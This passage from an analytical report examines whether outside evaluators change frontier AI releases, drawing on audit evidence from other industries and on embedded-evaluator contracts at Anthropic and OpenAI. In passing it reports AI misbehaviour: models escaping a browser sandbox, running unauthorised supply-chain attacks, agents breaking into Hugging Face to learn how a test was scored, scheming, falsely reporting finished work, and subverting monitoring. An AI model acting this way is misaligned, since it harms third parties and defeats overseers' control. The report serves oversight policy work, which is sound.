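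UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026. AISI reported on 28 September that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rate as 29.2 percent of runs with OpenAI's hacking filters off, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nothing public suggests that the result changed Astra's release.

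OpenAI imposed stronger safeguards on Astra, but it attributes them to its own findings. In its investigation, the model broke out of a web browser's protections and took control of the underlying computer, so OpenAI placed it at the highest risk level for hacking. The safeguards required at that level were meant to stop criminals from misusing the model and the model from acting without permission. OpenAI was therefore already working on the fault that UK AISI described. On 9 September, OpenAI also added a warning to Astra's system card that the absence of failures in its alignment tests didn't establish that the model was reliable in other settings.

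On the day UK AISI published its report, OpenAI announced that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of its task. Government testers usually share results with a developer before publishing them, so OpenAI may have known that outsiders had found the same kind of fault in the previous model. In explaining its decision, OpenAI mentioned only its own tests. A dated record of when OpenAI received UK AISI's results, and what it planned for GPT-6.1 at that point, could show whether those results affected the decision.

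The investigation of the Hugging Face attack came too late to have caused the pause that people might associate with it. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

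Eight days before the report, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. METR and Redwood researchers were inside OpenAI in July and August to study its monitoring, so the company might have heard some of their conclusions before it made these decisions. But it already had a strong reason to pause after learning that its agents had attacked another company.

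Hugging Face has the best claim of any outsider to have influenced the pause. It disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI established that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had no agreement with OpenAI to test anything, and it learned of the failure because it was attacked.

### How far the effects went

The table sorts these nine cases by the strongest effect anyone has linked to the outside finding. The possible effects, from weakest to strongest, are none, a repair, stronger safeguards, a delay, and no release.

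| Effect | Outside finding | When | What changed | Who says so | Would it have changed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Apollo: GPT-5.5 falsely reports finished work | Before release | Nothing reported | OpenAI | No change to explain |
| None | Reviewers: gaps in the gpt-oss experiment | Before release | The experiment, but not the release as far as is known | OpenAI | Probably not in the same way |
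| None | UK AISI: GPT-6 Astra makes unauthorised attacks in simulations | Tested before release, published 25 days after | Nothing visible | AISI for the finding | OpenAI was already working on the fault |
| None | METR and Redwood: how agents attacked Hugging Face | Published after the pause | Nothing visible | METR for the finding | The pause came first |
| Repair | Apollo: early Claude Opus 4 schemes | Before release | Further training | Anthropic | Probably |
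| Repair | CAISI: two flaws in ChatGPT agent | After release | OpenAI closed both | OpenAI | Probably not as soon |
| Repair | METR and Redwood: gaps in OpenAI's monitoring | During internal use | OpenAI closed them, but nobody outside has checked | OpenAI, through CNA | Some of it, perhaps |
| Stronger safeguards | UK AISI: weak biological safeguards in ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 | Testing began before release | Filters and enforcement | OpenAI | Unknown |
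| Stronger safeguards | UK AISI: a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 | Before release | Several updates, which UK AISI couldn't verify | OpenAI | Perhaps some of it |

Four cases had no visible effect on a model or its safeguards, three led to repairs and two to stronger safeguards. None led to a delayed or cancelled release, and there seems to be no public account of an outside tester stopping a frontier release. The closest candidates all have another explanation. Anthropic never released the version of Claude Opus 4 that Apollo warned about, but it probably hadn't planned to. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after its own tests. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 followed METR's estimate of how fast the company was progressing, but Amodei had already called for a slower pace.

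Two models that UK AISI tested in the spring of 2026 show how much discretion developers have over release. The institute gave both companies worrying results, finding that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had similar abilities to carry out cyberattacks, with Mythos perhaps slightly ahead. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations, while OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on filters to block dangerous requests. The companies' safeguards and commercial plans also differed, so this isn't a clean comparison, but their opposite decisions are hard to explain if the evaluator's findings determined what they released.

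Nine cases are too few to show that outsiders never delay a launch. Even if 28 percent of such findings led to a delay, there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none in nine cases. That calculation assumes a random sample, which these nine are not. Eight of them involve OpenAI, so we may learn little from them about xAI or Meta. A company might also keep quiet about a delay caused by an outsider, or might advertise the delay as proof that it takes safety seriously.

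As far as outsiders can tell, in all five cases where something changed, the company could make the change without moving a launch date. The flaws CAISI found took a day to repair, and OpenAI updated GPT-5.5's safeguards without waiting for UK AISI to test them again. One explanation is that companies accept advice until it would delay a launch. Another is that most of the faults were quick to fix, so a delay would have achieved nothing. GPT-5.5 fits the first explanation better, because OpenAI launched the model while a useful check was still outstanding.

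In all five cases, the company is also the main source for what it changed. Its account carries some weight, since OpenAI had little to gain by publishing that experts defeated its safeguards in six hours. But a developer can describe an outsider's finding accurately and still exaggerate how well it responded. UK AISI could not confirm the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, and METR and Redwood had not checked the repairs to OpenAI's monitoring. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI their full 61-page report and the right to remove sensitive details from the public summary, and they were not free to reveal what it removed.

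## Experiments and natural experiments on outside checks in other industries

None of the nine cases shows what the developer would have done without the outside finding. To learn that, a researcher would ideally assign outside evaluators to some frontier developers at random and compare their later releases with those of the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, which would be hard to run because there are few frontier developers and any of them could refuse to take part. The best causal evidence comes from other industries, especially from an experiment with factories in India.

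### Auditors whom polluters chose and paid

The High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat created a system of pollution audits in 1996 because the regulator's inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, every plant likely to pollute heavily had to hire an auditor, which for the plants in the experiment was a private firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's smoke and waste water, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

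Each plant chose its auditor, agreed the fee and could hire someone else the next year, so an audit firm gained business by being known as lenient. This incentive existed despite seemingly strict rules. Auditors needed scientific degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off any firm that filed inaccurate reports.

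In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found that audit fees were too low for the work required. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $500), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

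To find out how false the reports were, the researchers sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places soon afterwards. Auditors at these plants did not know that anyone would check. The legal limit for dust particles in smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors reported only 7 percent of plants above the limit, while the engineers found 59 percent above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the engineers' readings. If plants had really clustered just below the limit because they aimed to comply as cheaply as possible, the engineers would have found the same cluster.

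Across all pollutants, the engineers found that 44 percent of readings violated the limits, but the auditors reported only 15 percent, so the auditors hid about two thirds of the violations.

This is a well-measured example of what can happen when companies pay the people who check them, because the researchers had an independent measure of the truth. Credit ratings provide similar but less direct evidence. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Unlike a smoke reading, a credit rating is a forecast, so nobody could check it on the day it was issued. In this respect it is closer to a judgment about whether an AI model is safe.

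### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that qualified for these audits in two industrial regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants under new rules and left the other 240 under the old ones. They made four changes:

- *Who chose the auditor.* The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
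- *Who paid.* Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- *Re-checks.* Engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would repeat.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

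Under the new rules, auditors falsely reported about 5 percent of readings as within the limits, down from 29 percent. They still reported 39 percent of dust readings as just below the limit, while the engineers found only 14 percent in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limits when it worked under the new rules. The new rules therefore changed how firms reported, rather than only attracting honest ones.

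About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at plants under the new rules. The true effect could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about 0.4. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and limiting the influence of the highest 1 percent of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11. The new rules reduced water pollution more than air pollution, on which they had no clear effect.

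The new rules raised the share of readings within the legal limits by less than 3 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. The reduction in pollution came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to punish severely. According to its records, when its own inspectors found readings up to one and a half times the limit, fewer than 10 percent of its responses were as severe as a closure warning or an order to cut off the plant's electricity. For readings more than ten times the limit, the figure was over 70 percent. Plants seem to have cleaned up when they expected an honest report to bring a severe penalty. The others had little reason to change, even though the regulator now knew more about them.

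Duflo and colleagues estimate that the new rules cost about $1,300 per plant and brought about $7,300 in benefits, mostly from cleaner air and water. They call these figures far from definitive, partly because they counted the cost of pollution-control equipment but not of running it.

### Which change made auditors honest

Every plant under the new rules got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. There were too few plants to test the changes separately.

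Pay for accuracy started a year later than the other changes, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when the new pay began, probably because auditors became more honest again. But this evidence comes from comparing two years, not randomly chosen groups, so some other change between the years could explain the jump.

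There is also tentative evidence that re-checks make auditors report more accurately. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers began checking plants under the old rules as well. Auditors whose work they had recently checked at those plants then reported more accurately at other plants under the old rules, presumably because they realised they could be checked again. Higher income alone probably did little, since audit firms that earned more under the new rules continued to file false reports under the old ones.

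The changes probably depended on each other. If the researchers had added only re-checks, plants could still have rewarded lenient auditors by rehiring them. If they had added only payment from a central fund, plants could still have chosen auditors who would report favourably. If they had assigned auditors at random but left the fee at 24,000 rupees, many auditors could not have afforded to take the measurements. A government that copied only one change might not get the same fall in false reports.

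The new rules had no clear effect on whether plants filed audit reports. Around 30 percent of the plants in each group filed none in the first year, despite the threat of closure, and some of these plants claimed that the requirement did not apply to them. Duflo and colleagues also found signs that, under the old rules, the plants that did not report were especially dirty. They warn that the improvement could fade over time, for example if the engineers began to collude with the auditors they were checking.

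### Naming companies in public

The Gujarat auditors reported to a regulator that could punish a plant. In a second case, the auditors had no such regulator to back them and relied on publicity.

In May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru tested commercial software that guesses from a photograph whether a person is a man or a woman. Their *Gender Shades* study covered products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells its software as Face++. The photographs showed members of parliament, chosen to include similar numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. Software developers could buy the products, so the researchers could test them as customers. They sent the companies their results in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018, when the *New York Times* covered the study.

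*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) describes an August 2018 retest of the same products. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, two vendors that the first study had not named. In the table, the gap is a product's error rate for the group it served worst minus its error rate for the group it served best.

| Vendor | Named in the first study? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
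|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

In 2018, all five products made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women. The named vendors had reduced their error rates for this group by between 18 and 30 percentage points. Amazon's product misclassified 31 percent of these women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5 percent, but neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

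We can't tell from the table whether naming a company made it improve, because there are no 2017 figures for Amazon and Kairos, the two companies that weren't named. If Amazon's overall error rate had been 16 percent in 2017, it would have improved by about 7 points without being named, roughly as much as the named vendors. Raji and Buolamwini acknowledge that they can't tell how fast the unnamed products were improving.

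The researchers also did not choose the vendors at random. The first study picked large or influential companies, which may have had more money to fix their products and more reason to protect their reputations. Raji and Buolamwini added Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first study. Kairos was therefore a poor example of a company unaffected by the audit. Buolamwini also had a personal interest in the result, because she was measuring the effect of her own audit.

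Even so, *Gender Shades* probably had some influence. All three companies it named released new versions within seven months of receiving the results, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the study when they announced theirs. The software improved most for the group it had served worst in the study. If the technology had simply improved in general, that pattern would not necessarily have appeared, although products with the highest error rates also had the most room to improve.

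The repair also suited the companies because it made their products more accurate overall, and they could keep selling the old version until the new one was ready. A finding about a feature that customers liked, such as flattery, would be a harder test of an audit's influence.

A company can also improve more on a test than at the task behind it. The first study explained how to build a set of photographs like its own, and IBM made its own version, though nobody gave the companies the original photographs before the second test. A product that gets better at guessing gender may also not get better at recognising people. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology evaluated 189 algorithms, most of them for matching one photograph of a face to another. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white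 ones.

In June 2020, IBM left the facial recognition market, and Microsoft and Amazon stopped selling the technology to police, Amazon for at least a year. These decisions went further than updating a product, but they followed large protests over racial injustice, so it is hard to know how much the audits contributed.

### When companies decide whether the law applies

Under New York City's Local Law 144, employers that use certain software to choose among job applicants have had to hire an independent auditor every year since July 2023. The auditor compares how often the software favours people of different races and genders. The employer must publish the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the software.

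The study *Null Compliance* (2024) examined how employers responded in the first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, spending up to half an hour on each. After checking the results and contacting the employers, the researchers had found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Only 11 employers had published both.

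The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only if the software's score is the sole basis for a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules other conclusions, including a person's. Each employer judges for itself whether it meets these conditions, so two companies could use the same software and have different duties, depending on how much weight they say they give the score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders couldn't check whether that was true, so the study could count the employers that had complied but not those that had failed to.

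The published results looked good. Auditors divide the software's selection rate for each group of applicants by its rate for the group it selects most often. If it selects 50 percent of men and 35 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the published reports were below 0.8.

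There is reason to doubt that this means the software was fair. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed people who carry out these audits. According to *Null Compliance*, some of these auditors thought that many, and possibly most, products on the market fell below 0.8. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. The researchers also knew of one employer that had published a report with ratios below 0.8 and removed it before the study began, though the employer may have stopped using the software.

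Employers had a clear motive to withhold bad results. The New York law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a terrible ratio without breaking it. But an applicant or a federal agency could use that ratio as evidence in a discrimination case, which might cost the employer far more than the city's fines for not publishing, at most $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day). Companies in Polinsky and Shavell's model also publish good results and hide bad ones, but the model lets them do so openly. New York's law required publication, but employers' discretion over its scope let them avoid it. An employer could also protect itself by never commissioning an audit, but then it would not learn about any bias either.

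Enforcement was weak too. The city's consumer protection department relied on complaints, but applicants could seldom tell whether an employer was using software that the law covered. The researchers knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller concluded that enforcement was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, where the city had found very few. As in Gujarat, a second review found problems that the first had missed, but here the regulator itself had done the first review.

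The New York study describes what happened under the law but can't measure the law's effect. Nobody had comparable figures on bias from before the law took effect, and the researchers drew their sample largely from employers that recruit Cornell University graduates. The law may have made hiring fairer in ways that don't appear on a website. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York to comply.

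### How far the results transfer

The cases differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one rule.

| | Gujarat, old rules | Gujarat, new rules | Face analysis | New York hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The auditors chose the companies | The employer |
| Who paid | The plant | A central fund | Not the companies | The employer |
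| Re-checks | None that auditors expected | A random 20% of readings | One later test of every product | None built into the law |
| Who saw the results | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | Everyone | Everyone, if the employer published |
| Penalty for a bad result | Severe, but mostly for extreme pollution | The same | Bad publicity | None under this law, but a risk of lawsuits |
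| Outcome | Auditors hid about two thirds of violations | False reports fell by about 80%, and pollution fell | Named companies' errors fell | 18 reports from 391 employers |

The biggest obstacle to copying the Gujarat rules for AI is that they rely on an agreed measure of pollution and a legal limit. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, and both can compare them with that limit. Some AI tests come close. If an evaluator reports how often one version of a model gives false answers to a fixed set of questions, a second evaluator can check the result by repeating a random fifth of the questions. But two evaluators who test for scheming with different prompts may get different results even if both are careful and honest. Flattery and emotional dependence have no agreed measure or limit.

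Even a simple measure such as an error rate can be disputed. IBM ran its own version of the *Gender Shades* test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99 percent confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17 percent on the original photographs.

Paying for accuracy could even do harm where there is no agreed measure. In Gujarat, auditors earned more when their readings matched the engineers'. An AI evaluator paid the same way would have a reason to run the same tests as everyone else. If it found a kind of failure that the re-checkers had not looked for, it might appear less accurate and earn less. Random re-checks therefore suit routine tests better than open-ended searches for unknown failures.

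Random assignment requires many interchangeable auditors, and Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. Their organisations tend to specialise, so a random draw could assign biologists to test a model for scheming. A regulator could instead choose among the evaluators qualified in each subject, which would at least prevent the developer from picking the most lenient one.

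Changing who pays would be easier, since a central fund does not require an agreed measure of safety. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, customers, an industry levy or a regulator-run fund could pay instead of the developer, but they found too little evidence on these alternatives to recommend one. The Gujarat result supports a central fund as part of a package that includes independent assignment and re-checks, but it provides little evidence about a fund without them.

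The rate of false reports in Gujarat is also not an estimate of how often AI evaluators mislead the public. The Gujarat auditors were competing on price to produce reports that hardly anyone read. The few well-known AI evaluators have more to lose if someone exposes a false report, and some don't take the developer's money. Duflo and colleagues agree that reputation should work better when there are few auditors, but they think recent American history shows that it isn't enough without a regulator. Re-checking an AI evaluator's published results also would not reveal a softened conclusion or an omitted test.

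In both Gujarat and New York, the consequences of a finding shaped what companies did with it. Plants in Gujarat mostly cleaned up where the regulator was ready to punish them, and New York employers had more to fear from publishing a bad result than from hiding it. The same seems likely to hold for frontier AI, which suggests that better evaluations will change little where nobody is prepared to act on them, unless the repair is cheap or the publicity is damaging enough.

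Rules for AI developers could run into the same problem as the New York law. If a developer can decide whether a new version is different enough to need an outside evaluation, outsiders will have trouble telling a minor update from an evasion. Developers are easier to watch than employers because there are far fewer of them and their launches are public. Their internal use of models is harder to see, so a rule that covers it would need a way to find out which models a company is using.

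None of these studies measured whether an outside check could delay a launch, because the plants were already running and the face-analysis and hiring software was already in use. The studies are better evidence that outsiders can get problems fixed after release than that they can stop a release. The employer that stopped using hiring software for New York jobs came closest to withholding a product, but it acted because of the law's requirements, not because an auditor had found bias.

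## What contracts and laws let an evaluator do

In Gujarat, a court and a regulator wrote the rules for auditors, but at frontier AI companies the rules come mostly from private contracts. The developer has more bargaining power because it can always invite another evaluator. The contract determines who pays the evaluator, what it may investigate, what it can see and publish, and who receives its findings. A contract could also let the evaluator hold up a release, but none of the arrangements announced so far appears to do so.

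The most ambitious contracts date from the autumn of 2026. On 12 September, after Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems, Dario Amodei pledged that outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with the same access as employees. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Within ten weeks both companies had signed contracts with evaluators, on very different terms.

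### Accenture and METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in mid-September that it had chosen the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Staff from Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, are to test Claude's safeguards and assess whether the models act in line with human values. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide. Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, CNBC reports. Anthropic also said that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

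Accenture has a substantial commercial partnership with Anthropic, which seems to break the rule on other business in the evaluators' open letter. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude. NPR found that neither company's press release about the evaluation work addressed the possible conflict. Accenture's size reduces the concern, since it could survive losing Anthropic as a client more easily than a small testing company could. But a harsh report on Claude would embarrass the part of Accenture that recommends Claude to its customers.

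METR arrived a month later, and its six embedded staff have much the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customers' data, legally privileged material and the models' architecture (internal design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals. The company says it will generally share architectural details after an internal review if the stakes justify it. On other subjects, employees may talk to METR as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

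METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may then say whether it thinks the cuts were justified, but it can't reveal what was removed. In return, the METR team doing this work keeps it from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR had less freedom in its recent assessment of whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic could review and edit the summary of that work, although METR approved the final text.

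No other evaluator has these terms. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest so far. In the lowest tier, an evaluator studies a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may criticise in public. In September Anthropic presented Accenture as an embedded evaluator, but by 15 October it was describing every partnership except METR's as at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

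METR seems to have won its terms partly through hard bargaining. Reuters reported in October (via Channel NewsAsia) that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outsiders could publish because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR had publicly proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. An evaluator with its own funding and a strong reputation can hold out for such terms.

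Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. It concedes that the parallel is imperfect, and the difference is large for release decisions because bank examiners report to an authority that can order a bank to change what it does. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the company and the public but cannot order anyone to act.

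### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's principles for outside assessors, set out on 22 September, include giving the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This delay is normal for security flaws, because publishing one early helps attackers. It makes less sense for a finding that a model deceives its users, because customers could protect themselves as soon as they knew.

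The agreements followed on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They give four organisations different jobs.

| Evaluator | Assignment | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, testing four agreed claims |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed | One training run. A broader study of monitoring awaits agreement on its scope |
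| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the most detailed. Apollo can examine code, training data and unreleased models, and query versions of a model saved at different points in training. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. The company has agreed not to hide information merely because it looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

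Apollo will publish two reports, one on whether training encourages models to subvert human control and another on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. The removed information can include the evidence behind a conclusion, so readers could see the conclusion without being able to check the reasons for it. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

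OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may interview about confidential matters, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company approaches an assessor, the assessor must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, Boise State Public Radio reports. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it.

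Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the logs show the gap, Apollo can report it. If no log survives, Apollo has to ask OpenAI to confirm it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and how it limits the conclusions, but not what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's faulty memory and probably makes the final reports more accurate. It also gives OpenAI the most control over facts with no surviving record, which are the facts interviews are most useful for finding.

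METR will choose its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI concedes in a footnote to its announcement that this is less than METR had asked for. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, including the study of internal incidents. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, thinks Goodfire's assignment looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that writes mainly for the developer's researchers gives the public little protection.

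None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. They will mostly test models and the tools that monitor them. An auditor would also ask who approved a launch, what that person knew, and whether the decision followed the company's published policy. Transluce comes closest to this with a study of release decisions, planned to last about eight weeks in 2027.

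### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

Altman promised "employee-like access", a phrase with no fixed meaning. METR suggested a reasonable standard in October when it wrote that outside researchers should ideally have the access to code and infrastructure that an employee studying similar questions would have. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes this against OpenAI. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

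The November agreements fall short of METR's standard. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She says employees help an investigator find blind spots. An OpenAI researcher doesn't need permission to ask a colleague a question. Transluce said at the outset that its assessment was not comparable to one with employee-level access, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026).

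OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says the assessors have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. In a statement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI also says the agreements support the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from late September that promises independent assessments but not employee-level access. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly satisfy the Accord, though not Altman's pledge. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin calls them reasonable if OpenAI treats them as a first step.

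Apollo joined the argument in early December. Alex Meinke, its head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation as covering only one part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the company's plans for initial access, and said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during talks. Chen said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run to date, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could request more.

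Neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the limit lies. But Chen's point about the size of the run doesn't fully answer the complaint, because one of the four claims Apollo has to assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Records of a training run, however large, can't show what models did later, when staff were using them. OpenAI may intend to open its records of internal use in the second stage of the work. If it doesn't, Nightingale's researchers are probably right that Apollo will have to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

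The dispute also shows that Apollo's right to discuss the conditions of its work has some value. Less than three weeks after the announcement, the public knew that Apollo considered its access too narrow. A contracted tester under an ordinary confidentiality agreement might have had to stay silent about this until its report came out, or permanently.

### The three dismissals

These contracts were still under negotiation in October, when OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and a third safety researcher. Balesni and Korbak attribute their dismissals to their contacts with outside evaluators, but a spokesperson said all three had broken the company's policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". OpenAI says it remains committed to embedding external assessors.

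According to thezvi, all three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary, given what Altman had already promised. He says nobody had a good answer. After the dismissals, he wrote that former colleagues feared their personal phones would be searched for messages to evaluators. The three now also object to the November terms, arguing that the terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants.

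The company's explanation and the researchers' could both be correct. Someone can break a rule on sensitive information by telling an evaluator something it needs to know. To judge the case, an outsider would need to know what the three shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had tolerated similar sharing by others. The November rules at least reduce the uncertainty for approved employees, who now know they may speak. Unapproved employees have no way to discuss a concern with an assessor without OpenAI finding out.

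### How the terms compare

Of the new contracts, METR's with Anthropic and Apollo's with OpenAI are the best documented. They differ most in scope, interviews and how the evaluator can use what staff say.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR, which takes no payment from AI companies | OpenAI offers its outside testers payment, which some decline |
| Scope | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion, for agreed models and periods |
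| What the evaluator can see | Roughly what Anthropic's risk staff see, with three exceptions | Selected models, data and records |
| Interviews | Employees may share information as with a colleague | Employees whom OpenAI has approved |
| What it can publish | Its own findings, minus narrow categories of information | Two reports, minus confidential information; staff statements need confirmation |
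| Who hears the findings | The company and the public | The company and the public |
| Who can hold up a release | Anthropic | OpenAI |

As written, METR's terms are much better for finding failures that nobody thought to list in a contract. But they are new, and an evaluator can get less access than even a generous contract promises. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with GPT-6 Astra, and that SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment to fit but received four.

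### What the law adds

Altman and Amodei can withdraw their promises, and a competitor that never made any can ignore evaluators. Laws could prevent both, but by December 2026 governments had mostly encouraged outside evaluation or prepared for it, without making release depend on it.

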